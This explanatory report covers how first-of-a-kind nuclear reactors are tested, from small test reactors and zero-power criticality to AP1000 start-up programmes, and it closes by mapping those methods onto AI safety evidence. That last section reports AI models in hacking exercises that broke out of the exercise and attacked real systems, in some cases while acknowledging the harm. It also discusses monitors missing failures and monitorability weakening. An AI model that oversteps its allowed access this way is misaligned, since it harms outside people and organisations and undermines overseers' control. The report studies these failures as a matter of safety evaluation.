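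A regulator could reduce this risk without requiring a separate prototype for every design. It could place extra limits on the first plant, require its owner to share detailed test data, and withhold operating licences for later plants until the first had run for an agreed period. Customers would still face delays, but the company could correct frequent faults before they affected a whole fleet.

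## Small test reactors as a step towards commercial plants

A company can build a much smaller reactor first so that it does not have to learn everything from its first commercial plant. A small reactor produces less heat and contains less radioactive material, so a regulator can approve it on less evidence. The company can then use the results when it applies for a commercial licence. In the United States, either the NRC, through a non-power licence, or DOE can authorise the small reactor. Kairos Power, which is developing a salt-cooled reactor, sought permission from the NRC. In August 2025, DOE chose 11 projects for its own faster approval route. A year later, five reactors had sustained a chain reaction under DOE authorisation, four of them from that group.

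### Why a small reactor needs less evidence

The Atomic Energy Act provides separate licences for commercial and research reactors, and the requirement in 50.43(e) to demonstrate new safety features applies only to commercial ones. For research and test reactors, the Act requires the NRC to impose only the regulation needed to protect the public and national security. The owner of such a reactor may sell electricity, but no more than half of the annual cost of owning and running the reactor can go towards producing energy for sale.

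The applicant still has to submit a safety analysis and obtain a construction permit and an operating licence. But it can base much of its case on what the NRC's guidance calls the maximum hypothetical accident, which has to release more radioactive material than any credible accident. If people off site would be safe even then, the applicant does not have to predict every lesser accident precisely.

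For reactors with similar fuel and sites, the dose to the public is roughly proportional to P × f, where P is the reactor's power and f is the fraction of its radioactive material that escapes. Suppose a 35-megawatt reactor meets the dose limit as long as no more than 1% escapes. A 320-megawatt reactor would meet the same limit only if no more than about 0.11% escaped, so its owner would have to show that the barriers hold back about 99.9% of the material, rather than 99%.

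The size of a sudden surge in a reactor's chain reaction depends on how much reactivity is added and how quickly, not on the reactor's rated power, so a low-power reactor can still be dangerous. An accident at SL-1, a 3-megawatt reactor, killed three people. Developers of even a tiny reactor therefore need good evidence about its control rods.

### Kairos Power's sequence

Kairos's design uses TRISO fuel in pebbles, cooled by molten lithium-beryllium fluoride that contains no fuel. The company is building a series of test units and reactors, starting with three Engineering Test Units (ETUs) that have no nuclear fuel.

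| Stage | Power | Main purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETU 1 | Electric heaters only | Make the salt and pump it through a full-size model of Hermes | Pumped salt for over 2,000 hours |
| ETU 2 | None | Try out modular construction | Built |
| ETU 3 | None | Test concrete shielding and remote maintenance | First phase of tests finished |
| Hermes | 35 megawatts of heat | Run a complete nuclear core | Permit issued December 2023; under construction |
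| Hermes 2 | Up to 50 megawatts of electricity | Generate electricity | Permit issued November 2024; ground broken April 2026 |
| Commercial reactor | About 320 megawatts of heat in a published design | Sell electricity | Not yet licensed |

The unfuelled units let Kairos find mechanical faults cheaply. In ETU 3, for example, engineers are testing shielding plugs that let pipes pass through the concrete around the reactor, and remote tools for connecting and disconnecting those pipes, according to World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026). ETU 1 was full size and used the real salt, so it avoided the distortions of a small loop filled with oil.

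But an electrically heated unit produces no neutrons. In a reactor, neutrons turn some of the lithium in the salt into tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that can pass through hot metal. They also damage graphite and steel. The temperature of the fuel and salt affects the chain reaction. Hermes should provide Kairos's first measurements of all these effects together. Kairos planned to run it for about four years, so it will provide little data on how parts age over decades.

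The planned increase in power from Hermes to Hermes 2 has grown. The Hermes 2 permit originally covered two 35-megawatt reactors sharing a turbine. In August 2025, when Kairos agreed to supply electricity to the Tennessee Valley Authority for Google's data centres, it changed the plan to a single reactor producing up to 50 megawatts of electricity. At an efficiency of 45%, that requires about 110 megawatts of heat, three times as much as Hermes produces. The commercial design is about three times as large as the new Hermes 2.

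Kairos also started work on Hermes 2 before Hermes had run. This overlap could save years, but Kairos may learn some lessons from Hermes after it has poured the concrete and ordered the main components for Hermes 2. It would benefit most if it left until last the parts of Hermes 2 that are most likely to change because of results from Hermes.

### Two reactors with fuel dissolved in salt

In September 2024 the NRC issued a construction permit to Abilene Christian University in Texas for a 1-megawatt reactor with uranium dissolved in fluoride salt. At that power it counts as a research reactor. Under NRC rules, a liquid-fuelled reactor above 1 megawatt is a "testing facility", which has to meet stricter requirements. The university still needs an operating licence.

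The university's partner, Natura Resources, wants to sell a plant that produces 100 megawatts of electricity. The small reactor could supply measurements of salt chemistry and corrosion from modern instruments with full calibration records, which the old Oak Ridge experiment often cannot. But low power makes some problems slower to study, such as the cracking that tellurium caused in the metal at Oak Ridge. If a litre of salt in the commercial plant produced 20 times as much heat as a litre in the research reactor, the research reactor would take 20 years to create as much tellurium per litre as the commercial plant would in one year.

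The Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment is following the DOE route. Southern Company, TerraPower and Idaho National Laboratory plan to run it at less than half a megawatt in the laboratory's LOTUS facility. It would be the first fast reactor with fuel dissolved in chloride salt. Its main purpose is to measure how the chain reaction behaves when the fuel flows and some delayed neutrons appear outside the core. The laboratory has begun making the fuel salt, and start-up is planned for around 2028.

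The designers kept the core small by using highly enriched uranium, which a commercial plant would not use. Commercial fuel contains a lot of uranium-238, which absorbs more neutrons as it heats up and so slows the chain reaction almost instantly. Highly enriched fuel contains very little uranium-238, so the experiment is a poor test of this effect. It can still test calculations of how the salt's expansion slows the chain reaction.

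### The DOE pilot programme

President Trump's Executive Order 14301, signed in May 2025, set a goal of bringing at least three test reactors to criticality by 4 July 2026 under DOE authorisation. The process has four steps: DOE and the company agree on the design requirements and the approach to the safety analysis, DOE reviews a preliminary safety analysis, it reviews a final one, and it checks that the plant, staff and procedures are ready. These steps resemble the NRC's, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026), but they have gone much faster. Antares, the first company through, had its preliminary analysis approved in January 2026 and its final one by early April, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Antares receives DOE approval for pilot reactor safety analysis* (2026).

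Four reactors met the deadline:

- **Antares's Mark-0**, at Idaho National Laboratory, in early June. It uses TRISO fuel, and the design relies on heat pipes, sealed tubes in which sodium boils at the hot end and condenses at the cold end.
- **Valar Atomics' Ward 250**, in Utah, later in June. This is a helium-cooled, TRISO-fuelled reactor rated at 5 megawatts.
- **Deployable Energy's Unity**, at Idaho National Laboratory, on 1 July.
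- **Aalo Atomics' Critical Test Reactor**, also in Idaho, at 20 minutes past midnight on 4 July. It has a full-scale core for the company's planned sodium-cooled reactor.

Oklo's Groves, a low-power reactor in Texas for developing isotope production, followed in August. That month, Westinghouse completed similar tests of its eVinci microreactor in Nevada, outside the pilot programme (Patel, 2026, *Westinghouse eVinci Reaches Criticality Milestone at Nevada Test Site*).

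### What zero-power criticality confirms

In a zero-power test, the reactor does not reach its full operating temperature, and no working fluid actively removes heat (World Nuclear News, *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026).

Operators approach criticality gradually, with a small neutron source in or near the core. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, the core multiplies the source neutrons by

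M = 1/(1 − k).

At k = 0.9 the core multiplies source neutrons tenfold, and at k = 0.99 a hundredfold. As operators add fuel or move the control rods, they plot the inverse of this multiplication, 1/M, which falls towards zero as k approaches 1. The plot lets them estimate where criticality will occur before they reach it. Comparing the result with the designers' prediction directly checks the core calculation and can reveal an error like the 2% one in modern models of the Oak Ridge reactor.

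Once the reactor is critical, operators can measure rod worth, the reactivity that a control rod adds or removes. They withdraw the rod slightly and time the rise in power. For a small added reactivity ρ, the time the power takes to grow by a factor of 2.7 is roughly

T = (β − ρ)/(λρ),

where β is the share of delayed neutrons and λ is the average rate at which their parent atoms decay. With β at 0.7%, λ at 0.08 per second and a measured T of 75 seconds, ρ is 0.1%. Repeating this along the rod's length shows how much shutdown capability the rods have in a cold core with fresh fuel.

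The test also confirms that the company can make and load the fuel, and that its instruments and rod drives work. Aalo said its test had validated its supply chain, reactor physics, control systems and fuelling procedures at commercial scale, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). This seems a fair description except for the control systems, which have not yet had to respond to a hot core.

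A zero-power test provides almost no information about heat removal. A reactor that ran at 10 watts for 100 hours would produce one kilowatt-hour of heat, which a 3-megawatt reactor produces in just over a second. So few atoms split that there is hardly any decay heat to remove afterwards, and the fuel is practically unused.

Tests at room temperature also don't measure feedback at operating temperature. Suppose that each degree of warming reduces a core's reactivity by 0.005%. Heating the core from 20°C to 700°C then reduces it by 3.4%. If the designers' estimate of this effect is wrong by a fifth, the error at full temperature is about 0.7%, as large as the delayed neutron fraction, but a room-temperature test would not detect it. Heating the core electrically would reveal part of the error, but not the effect of the uneven temperatures that fission produces.

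The Department of Energy therefore overstated the result when it announced that the Mark-0 test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely", although it added that commercial use would require further tests and an NRC licence. John Wagner, the Idaho laboratory's director, was more careful. *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (Patel, 2026) quotes him explaining that the test did not involve running at full power or generating electricity, though he also called it "proof that the system works".

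Antares's evidence on heat removal comes from a separate test. Its chief executive, Jordan Bramble, said the company had run an electrically heated prototype at full thermal power for more than six months. Because the two tests examined neutron behaviour and heat separately, neither shows how they affect each other, which determines whether the reactor stabilises or overheats when cooling fails.

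### Whether any has run at power

By early December 2026, none of the five DOE-authorised reactors that had reached criticality appears to have run at substantial power. Antares and Aalo plan to generate electricity in 2027 with later reactors. Antares's power-producing model, Mark-1, was still in DOE review in late October, as Patel (2026) reported in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*. In November DOE cleared Groves for unrestricted operation, but Groves is a low-power reactor that Oklo will use for training, equipment tests and nuclear measurements.

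Radiant's Kaleidos, a helium-cooled reactor that fits in a shipping container, is the closest to a real power test. DOE authorised its start-up on 4 December after a readiness review of more than three weeks (Joule Post, *DOE Clears Radiant's 1 MW Kaleidos Microreactor for Startup at Idaho Lab*, 2026). By 7 December the core was half loaded and Radiant expected criticality within days. The company plans to reach 1 megawatt of heat by the end of the year, then the full 3 megawatts and full temperature, and finally to run at full power for at least 150 hours without operator action (World Nuclear News, *Kaleidos microreactor to start up at test bed 'in days'*, 2026).

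If the test succeeds, Radiant will have measured temperature feedback, heat removal and some decay heat in a reactor of the size it intends to sell. The announced phases do not include a deliberate loss of cooling, which would provide the most useful safety evidence. A 150-hour run is also too short to test the endurance of fuel that is supposed to last five years.

### The dispute over DOE authorisation

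Supporters of the pilot programme can point to how quickly two of its reactors reached criticality. Antares took under a year from concept, and Aalo took under eight months from groundbreaking. Antares (2026) argues that the industry needs "efficient, iterative reactor testing, not a decade per design". There is a good engineering case for this. A company that finds an error in its core calculation after one year can correct it before committing to a factory, and the problems at Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain came from hardware that analysts had judged acceptable on paper. The Department of Energy (2026) also presents the four criticalities as evidence that regulatory reform can speed up innovation.

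Critics object to the deadline, the rules and the lack of independence. The President chose 4 July 2026 because it was the country's 250th anniversary, not for a technical reason. Bramble said his team "treated the schedule as non-negotiable". That attitude is admirable in a builder, but it is a concern in a safety review because someone has to be free to stop the work. The deadline has passed, but similar pressure remains because Radiant already has military orders and another executive order calls for a reactor to be running on a domestic military base by 30 September 2028.

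Critics also point to reported cuts in DOE's safety directives and to the department's role in both promoting and authorising these reactors. The NRC has partly addressed the concern about independence by letting its staff observe DOE's reviews, ask questions and submit comments, under guidance signed in December 2025. In Camacho (2026), *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*, former NRC general counsel Brooke Poole Clark says the guidance shows that DOE's process does not replace the NRC's own. But DOE still decides whether a reactor can start up.

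The supporters have the better argument about the zero-power tests. With almost no radioactive material in the core, even a badly designed reactor could do little harm beyond its site, although a sudden power surge could kill people next to the reactor. The critics' argument gets stronger as the reactors run longer and hotter, because each hour at power adds to the radioactive material that could escape. It is strongest if a company later uses DOE's conclusions, not just the measurements, in a commercial application under 50.43(f).

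### Which results carry over to the commercial plant

Suppose a company tests passive cooling in a 10-megawatt gas-cooled reactor and then designs an 80-megawatt version with the same shape and the same power per cubic metre. The larger core is twice as tall and twice as wide. It has eight times the decay heat but only four times the outer surface, so each square metre has to shed twice as much heat. If heat reaches the surface by conduction, the temperature difference between the centre and the edge grows with the square of the core's width. A difference of 200°C in the test reactor would become 800°C in the larger one. The larger reactor could therefore melt its control rods even if the small one passed its test easily.

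Designers compensate for this by making larger cores tall and thin or by reducing their power per cubic metre, but either change makes the new core less like the one they tested.

A larger core can also behave in ways that a small one cannot. Xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, builds up and decays over hours, which can make the power in a large core drift slowly from one end to the other and back. In a small core, neutrons from one end reach the other and even out the difference, so a test there would not reveal this oscillation.

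Which test results still apply to a commercial plant depends on whether its fuel or its coolant differs from the test reactor's. TRISO particles tested in helium should also hold back fission products in salt if their coatings stay intact, but the helium test does not show how salt affects the pebble around them. Oklo expects to use Groves to test control rod drives and train staff for Aurora, its sodium-cooled fast reactor. Those lessons could carry over well, but most measurements of the Groves core will not. Oklo expects the core measurements to be useful mainly for isotope production and perhaps for light-water reactors.

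Developers usually address these gaps by validating a code on the small reactor and using it to predict the large one's behaviour. This is sound where the same processes dominate in both reactors and the large reactor's dimensionless groups stay within the tested range. A company can make the argument much more convincing by publishing its predictions before each test, as EBR-II's engineers did, and by changing one important feature at a time. Kairos is keeping its fuel and coolant the same from Hermes onwards and changing mainly the size, so if Hermes 2 behaves differently, the company can start by investigating the effects of size.

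Radiant has removed most of the size problem by testing the reactor it plans to sell. Deep Fission, another company in the pilot programme, hopes to go further and convert its demonstration reactor in Kansas into a commercial plant with an NRC licence. Neither company can remove the difference in running time between a test and commercial operation. By the 3/n rule, a fault-free 150-hour run would rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that occur more often than about once every 50 hours.

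## Testing the first plant as it starts up

The owner of the first commercial plant has to bring it to full power in stages, even if a company has already run a small test reactor. US owners do this through an initial test programme, which starts before they load fuel. At each stage they compare measurements with predictions and decide whether to continue. For a new design, this is often the first chance to check those predictions at full size.

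For light-water reactors, the NRC describes an acceptable programme in Regulatory Guide 1.68, *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). An owner can use other methods but must justify them. Past owners have typically allowed at least nine months for testing before fuel loading and three months afterwards. The programme also checks the construction work and lets operators practise their procedures.

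### Before fuel loading

Engineers first test individual parts, checking, for example, how quickly valves close and how much water pumps deliver. They then fill the cooling system and pressurise it cold, mainly to look for leaks. At Vogtle 3 in Georgia, the first AP1000 built in the United States, this cold test was the first time the reactor and auxiliary systems had run together, according to World Nuclear News' *US AP1000 reactor passes pre-commissioning test*.

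In the hot functional tests that follow, the main coolant pumps heat the water by churning it. Westinghouse planned to run the AP600's pumps at full flow for at least 240 hours and heat the water to 285°C, according to the NRC's *Summary of Meeting with Westinghouse to Discuss the Initial Test Program* (1996). Engineers measure how far the pipes move as they warm and expand, and how much they vibrate. Each test procedure defines the acceptable results in advance. If a result falls outside them, the owner has to fix the problem and usually repeat the test. Repairs are much easier at this stage because nothing is radioactive yet.

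A plant with a combined licence also needs an NRC finding that its construction meets the licence's acceptance criteria. Vogtle 3 received this finding on 3 August 2022, according to Westinghouse (2022).

### Fuel loading and low-power tests

Operators add fuel in small steps and plot the inverse neutron multiplication, as in a zero-power test. They compare each reading with a prediction. They stop loading if the readings are unexpected, if a neutron detector or the emergency boron system fails, or if the control room loses contact with the loading crew.

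After the fuel is loaded, plant staff time how quickly each control rod drops. The NRC advises retesting any rod whose time is more than two standard deviations from the average. The AP1000 has 69 rod assemblies, so about three would fall outside that range by chance even if all were working normally. Repeating the test helps distinguish a slow rod from ordinary variation.

Before the first chain reaction, engineers predict the boron concentration and rod positions at which the reactor will become critical, and decide what to do if the prediction is wrong. The power should take at least about 30 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7. With the delayed-neutron values used earlier for measuring rod worth, this limits the added reactivity to about 0.2%, less than a third of the level at which the chain reaction could grow without delayed neutrons.

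The next tests normally take place below 5% power. Engineers measure how temperature, boron and control rods affect the chain reaction, and check that the rods could still shut down the reactor if the most effective one stuck. They also compare the measured distribution of neutrons with the prediction. A mismatch could mean that a fuel assembly is in the wrong place or that a rod has come loose from its drive.

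### Power plateaus and hold points

The owner then raises the power in steps, with major tests at about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. For pressurised-water reactors, the NRC recommends hold points for at least the first three levels. At a hold point, designated staff must review and approve the results before the power goes any higher.

The predictions at this stage should be realistic. Suppose an accident analysis pessimistically predicts a peak pressure of 170 bar after the turbine stops, while a realistic calculation predicts 160 bar. A measured peak of 168 bar would be below the pessimistic prediction, but it would show that the code had underestimated the pressure rise.

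Before each power increase, engineers use the latest measurements to estimate how close the fuel would come to its limits if power rose to the level that triggers automatic shutdown during the next step. This level is higher than the planned power. Suppose the next step is 75% power, with automatic shutdown set at 90%, and the limit is 50 kilowatts per metre of fuel rod. If the hottest rod produces 20 kilowatts per metre at 50% power, it should produce about 36 at 90%, so the owner could go on to 75%. If it produces 30 at 50% power, the estimate rises to 54, and the owner would have to stay at 50% until engineers had resolved the problem.

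Operators also cause some disturbances deliberately. At 10–20% power, they simulate losing the turbine generator and all outside electricity. At full power, they stop the turbine and disconnect the generator from the grid. Power Magazine's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing* reports that a transformer fire outside the reactor interrupted this testing for a month in 2016 at Watts Bar 2, a conventional nuclear plant in Tennessee. The plant responded as designed, so the fire served as an unplanned test.

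NRC inspectors watch some tests and check selected results, but under the guide the owner's staff decide whether to proceed from each hold point.

### Tests only for the first AP1000s

Some tests measure how a new feature behaves in any plant of the same design, rather than whether workers have built a particular plant correctly. In 1996, Westinghouse proposed running such a test on only the first AP600 if it measured something new, earlier tests had not measured it, and the result would not vary between plants.

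The AP1000 had seven tests that only the first plant had to complete and two that each of the first three plants had to complete. Sanmen 1 in China, which first became critical in June 2018, completed all nine. Sanmen 2 and Haiyang 1 repeated the two required of all three plants. The table gives the dates on which the NRC let Vogtle 3 and 4 rely on these results. The dates come from MDEP's *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position* (2021), by Chinese, Indian and US regulators.

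| Test | What engineers checked | Stage | NRC approval for Vogtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling tank heat-up | Hot and cold layers as the passive heat exchanger warms the tank | Before fuel | January 2019 |
| Reactor vessel internals | Vibration | Before fuel | January 2019 |
| Pressurizer surge line | Temperature layers and pipe movement | Before fuel | January 2020 |
| Natural circulation through steam generators | Heat removal without pumps | Low power | December 2019 |
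| Natural circulation through passive heat exchanger | Heat removal without pumps | Low power | December 2019 |
| Misaligned control rods | Whether instruments detect them | 30–50% power | December 2019 |
| Load following | Control over a daily power cycle | Power ascension | December 2019 |
| Core makeup tanks (three plants) | Change from circulation to draining while hot | Before fuel | January 2019 |
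| Depressurisation (three plants) | Valve operation and forces on the refuelling tank | Before fuel | October 2019 |

Skipping the last two tests also reduces wear on the plant. *Verification Programs*, an NRC draft review of the AP1000, notes that both tests cause large temperature changes in major components. Westinghouse had planned to do them only on the first AP600, but proposed doing them on three AP1000 plants to confirm that the passive systems worked consistently.

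The natural-circulation test through the steam generators shows how a start-up test can check a design calculation. Combining the two equations for a natural-circulation loop gives

ΔT ∝ K^(1/3) × Q^(2/3),

where ΔT is the temperature rise across the core, K is the loop's resistance and Q is the heat. A loop with twice the expected resistance would have a temperature rise 26% higher than predicted. At Sanmen 1, the rise had to be no greater than the design limit for the measured power. Southern Nuclear, which runs Vogtle, concluded that it was, as Rankin (2019), in *Audit Report for Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4*, reported. The public version leaves out the details of the comparison, so outsiders cannot see how large the margin was.

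In the control-rod test, the measured power distribution agreed with predictions and stayed within limits. One detector outside the core gave a questionable reading, but Westinghouse judged its response acceptable and the NRC agreed.

The case for skipping a test at later plants depends on their similarity to the first ones, because three successes alone prove little. If 63% of plants would fail a test, three randomly chosen plants would still have a 5% chance of all passing. Southern Nuclear therefore had to show that design changes at either site did not affect the results.

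The regulators had agreed on 21 preconditions for this kind of reuse, and MDEP found that three were not met for Vogtle. No independent panel oversaw the most important tests, Westinghouse did not state whether later plants could skip them, and nobody considered the experience that Vogtle's operators would miss. Westinghouse's statement would also have covered any unexpected behaviour, even in tests that passed. The regulators concluded that these preconditions had not been necessary for safety, although the NRC was in effect judging its own decision. They also said that skipping a test always costs less than doing it.

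As a further check, Southern Nuclear's staff and US inspectors watched some of the tests in China. But Southern Nuclear had originally planned to do all the tests itself. It asked to skip them only after the Chinese plants had finished the pre-operational tests, when it was too late to arrange full observation or an independent panel.

### Faults found at Vogtle 3, Olkiluoto 3 and Monju

Four AP1000s were already running in China when Vogtle 3 was starting up, but its own pipes and machinery still had to go through the ordinary start-up tests. In January 2023, its owners disclosed that a pipe in the cooling system was vibrating, which delayed the first chain reaction until March. A faulty hydrogen seal in the generator then helped push commercial operation back to the end of July.

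Olkiluoto 3 in Finland was the first EPR to begin construction, although two in China started up before it. During hot functional tests in 2018, the surge line between the pressurizer and the main cooling loop vibrated too much, and engineers had to add dampers. The plant reached full power in September 2022, but the following month inspectors found cracks in the impellers of all four main feedwater pumps. Regular electricity production did not start until April 2023.

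The test programme revealed the surge line problem before anyone loaded fuel, but the feedwater pumps had to run at high power before the damage appeared. A scaled test loop would probably not have revealed either fault, because vibration and metal fatigue depend on the exact shape, supports and flow in the full-size equipment.

In 1995, vibration broke a thermometer casing at Monju, Japan's prototype sodium-cooled fast reactor, while the reactor was at about 40% power during its start-up tests. Raising the power in stages exposed the fault before the reactor reached full power, but did not prevent a sodium leak and fire.

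### Accidents, ageing and financial pressure

Start-up tests cover normal operation and fairly mild disturbances. The NRC advises owners not to run any test that they have not analysed or that falls outside the assumptions of the plant's accident analysis. The precaution is sensible, but it means the tests provide no direct evidence about severe accidents.

The lower decay heat of a new core is another limitation. As a rough approximation, decay heat is proportional to

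t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2),

where t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor ran beforehand at constant power. A day after shutdown, a core that has run for ten days gives off only about half as much heat as one that has run for three years. Engineers partly avoid this problem by using a low level of fission to imitate decay heat, as in the natural-circulation tests. But they still cannot measure the nuclear behaviour of an equilibrium core.

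A few months of tests also reveal little about slow wear. Taishan 1 in China, the first EPR to start up, began commercial operation in December 2018. In July 2021 its operators shut it down because of damaged fuel rods.

Justice Douglas's warning about money already invested applies strongly at this stage, because the owner has spent nearly all the money needed to build the plant. If a plant cost $15 billion and its owner pays 5% interest a year, each month of delay costs about $62 million in interest alone. The NRC wants owners to complete the power increases in an "orderly and expeditious manner", partly because a long delay may be a sign of poor management or design problems. That preference also gives the staff at a hold point another reason to keep going.

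The pressure is probably weaker for faults that could wreck expensive equipment, because an owner would lose more money by ignoring them. It matters more when a result suggests a safety margin is smaller than predicted but the plant seems to run normally. Setting the acceptance criteria before the test helps, because the owner then has to justify any departure from them. An independent group with the power to block the next power increase would be a stronger safeguard.

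### Non-water reactors and microreactors

Regulatory Guide 1.68 does not directly apply to reactors that are not cooled by water. The NRC's interim guidance for these designs covers inspections after manufacture and construction, start-up tests and the acceptance criteria in a licence. The general sequence of tests can stay the same, but many of the measurements have to change. The owner of a sodium-cooled reactor has to heat the pipes before filling them so that the sodium does not freeze. A gas-cooled reactor has no boiling limit to check, so the helium's radioactivity and the calculated fuel temperature matter more. The intermediate power levels used for testing also have to suit the design. At Fort St. Vrain, for example, temperature fluctuations appeared between 30% and 70% power.

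The plan for NuScale's larger design is to test each reactor module before loading its fuel. The NRC's *Initial Test Program and Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria*, a draft review of that design, also lists four first-of-a-kind tests.

Microreactors could change where the tests happen. Some companies want to load and test them in a factory, then ship them to customers. In June 2025, the NRC announced three decisions to make this possible:

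- A factory may load fuel under a licence to possess it, as long as the reactor has features that prevent a chain reaction.
- A fuelled reactor with those features does not count as "in operation". Operation starts when someone removes them, according to Utility Dive.
- The NRC's staff may use the rules for non-power reactors to authorise tests in the factory.

In preliminary wording for Part 53 from December 2024, the NRC proposed requiring at least two independent physical mechanisms to prevent a chain reaction, each sufficient on its own.

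Factory testing lets a company find faults while its engineers and tools are close by. But a full-power test makes the reactor highly radioactive before it travels, while a zero-power test provides almost no evidence about heat removal. Transport could also loosen parts or damage instruments. Measurements of the core's nuclear behaviour may still be valid at the customer's site, but the owner would need to recheck the control rods, sensors, seals and connections there. Similarly, one of the regulators' 21 preconditions for reusing test results is that tests of correct manufacturing and installation must always take place on the plant itself.

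Small reactors can also have fewer steps on the way to full power. Radiant has announced one intermediate level for Kaleidos, at a third of full power. The Department of Energy's MARVEL microreactor in Idaho is due to undergo a "dry" criticality test (one without coolant) in 2027 and reach full power by 2028, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Marvel cleared for dry criticality*. Testing without coolant makes errors in the nuclear calculations easier to find, but engineers still have to measure how the coolant affects the chain reaction once they add it.

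## What comparable evidence for a new AI system would be

Like the owner of a first-of-a-kind reactor, a company that releases a new AI model has to predict how a system will behave in service before anyone has used it there. Most of a model's behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of text and practice tasks, so engineers can't read it off a design drawing as they can the height of a water tank. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by writing programs, browsing the internet and operating other software. An agent might damage computers that its users never meant it to touch, or help a criminal make a weapon. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable agent could escape human control.

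Congress has not passed an equivalent of 50.43(e) for AI, but the rule's three demands translate fairly easily.

### The three demands of the reactor rule

A reactor applicant needs separate evidence for each safety feature. An AI developer's safety features include training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, filters called classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, sandboxes that wall an agent off from other computers, and monitors that watch what it does. The developer would have to measure how often each one fails. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the gap changed the company's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

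The safeguards would also have to work together. Developers commonly use one language model to monitor another, as *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) explains. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses one in 100 harmful actions. If these failures are independent, one task in a million ends in undetected harm. But if the two models had similar training, the monitor may approve the same actions that the agent wrongly considers harmless, and multiplying the two rates would then understate the risk. The same problem arises with four copies of one reactor protection program.

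Finally, the developer would need enough data to assess its method of prediction. A reactor developer uses a safety-analysis code, while an AI developer usually relies on a set of tests, called evaluations, and an argument that behaviour in the tests is a good guide to behaviour in service. The AI developer could check that argument by predicting how often a model will misbehave in use and then counting how often it does. The data would have to cover long tasks and groups of agents as well as short conversations, much as the reactor rule requires data that cover equilibrium cores.

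### Which kinds of evidence match

| Reactor evidence | Closest AI practice | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|
| Separate-effects test | Evaluation of one capability | Well for what a model can do, less well for what it can't |
| Integral test | Whole agent in a realistic setting | Well, unless the agent behaves differently in tests |
| Scale model | Small models used to predict a large one | For average accuracy, but not for particular behaviours |
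| Staged increase in power | Use by the developer's staff, then limited release | Partly, because it limits the number of failures but not their severity |
| Operating experience | Monitoring in use | Well, as long as monitors can detect failures |

A single-capability evaluation might give a model 100 hacking exercises and count how many it solves. Like a separate-effects test, it is repeatable and easy to interpret. It also supports the simplest safety argument, that a model cannot cause a disaster beyond its abilities. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, though, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time. The argument also no longer holds once models pass the tests. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated AI research had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to be informative. Anthropic still rated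 that risk as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is.

Tests of whole agents can reveal failures that narrower tests miss. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model an exercise in hacking a simulated network to retrieve protected data. The testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet and turned off the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

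Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation to find out why. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Testing only the model's answers would therefore have given a reassuring result. The NRC's staff wanted integral tests of the AP600 for a similar reason. The researchers also found similar results in models from other companies.

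Such tests can themselves be hazardous, as a prototype reactor can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

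Expanding an AI agent's permissions in stages resembles raising a reactor's power more closely than a staged release does. A reactor at 25% power produces a quarter of its full heat, so a fault usually does less damage, but a model released to only 1% of customers is just as capable in each conversation as it would be after a full release. With permissions, a developer could first let an agent read files, then change them, and only later contact the outside world, reviewing the results before each step.

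AI systems accumulate operating experience much faster than nuclear reactors. If a model completes a million tasks in a day without a serious failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about three failures per million tasks. A reactor fleet would need centuries to collect a comparable record. This bound holds only if future tasks resemble the ones already completed and someone would have noticed a failure.

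Failures are hard to notice at this scale. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three of its four incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

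Monitoring may also become less reliable in new models, whereas a reactor's thermometers do not get worse as its power increases. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers do not yet understand their limits well. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in new models, some faster than AISI had expected.

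### Predicting a large model from small ones

The designers of a scaled reactor test start from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. AI developers have no such theory, but they do have some reliable empirical curves. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, tends to follow

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computing used in training, L₀ is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and a and b are constants fitted to small models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing reduces the removable part of the loss by about 11%.

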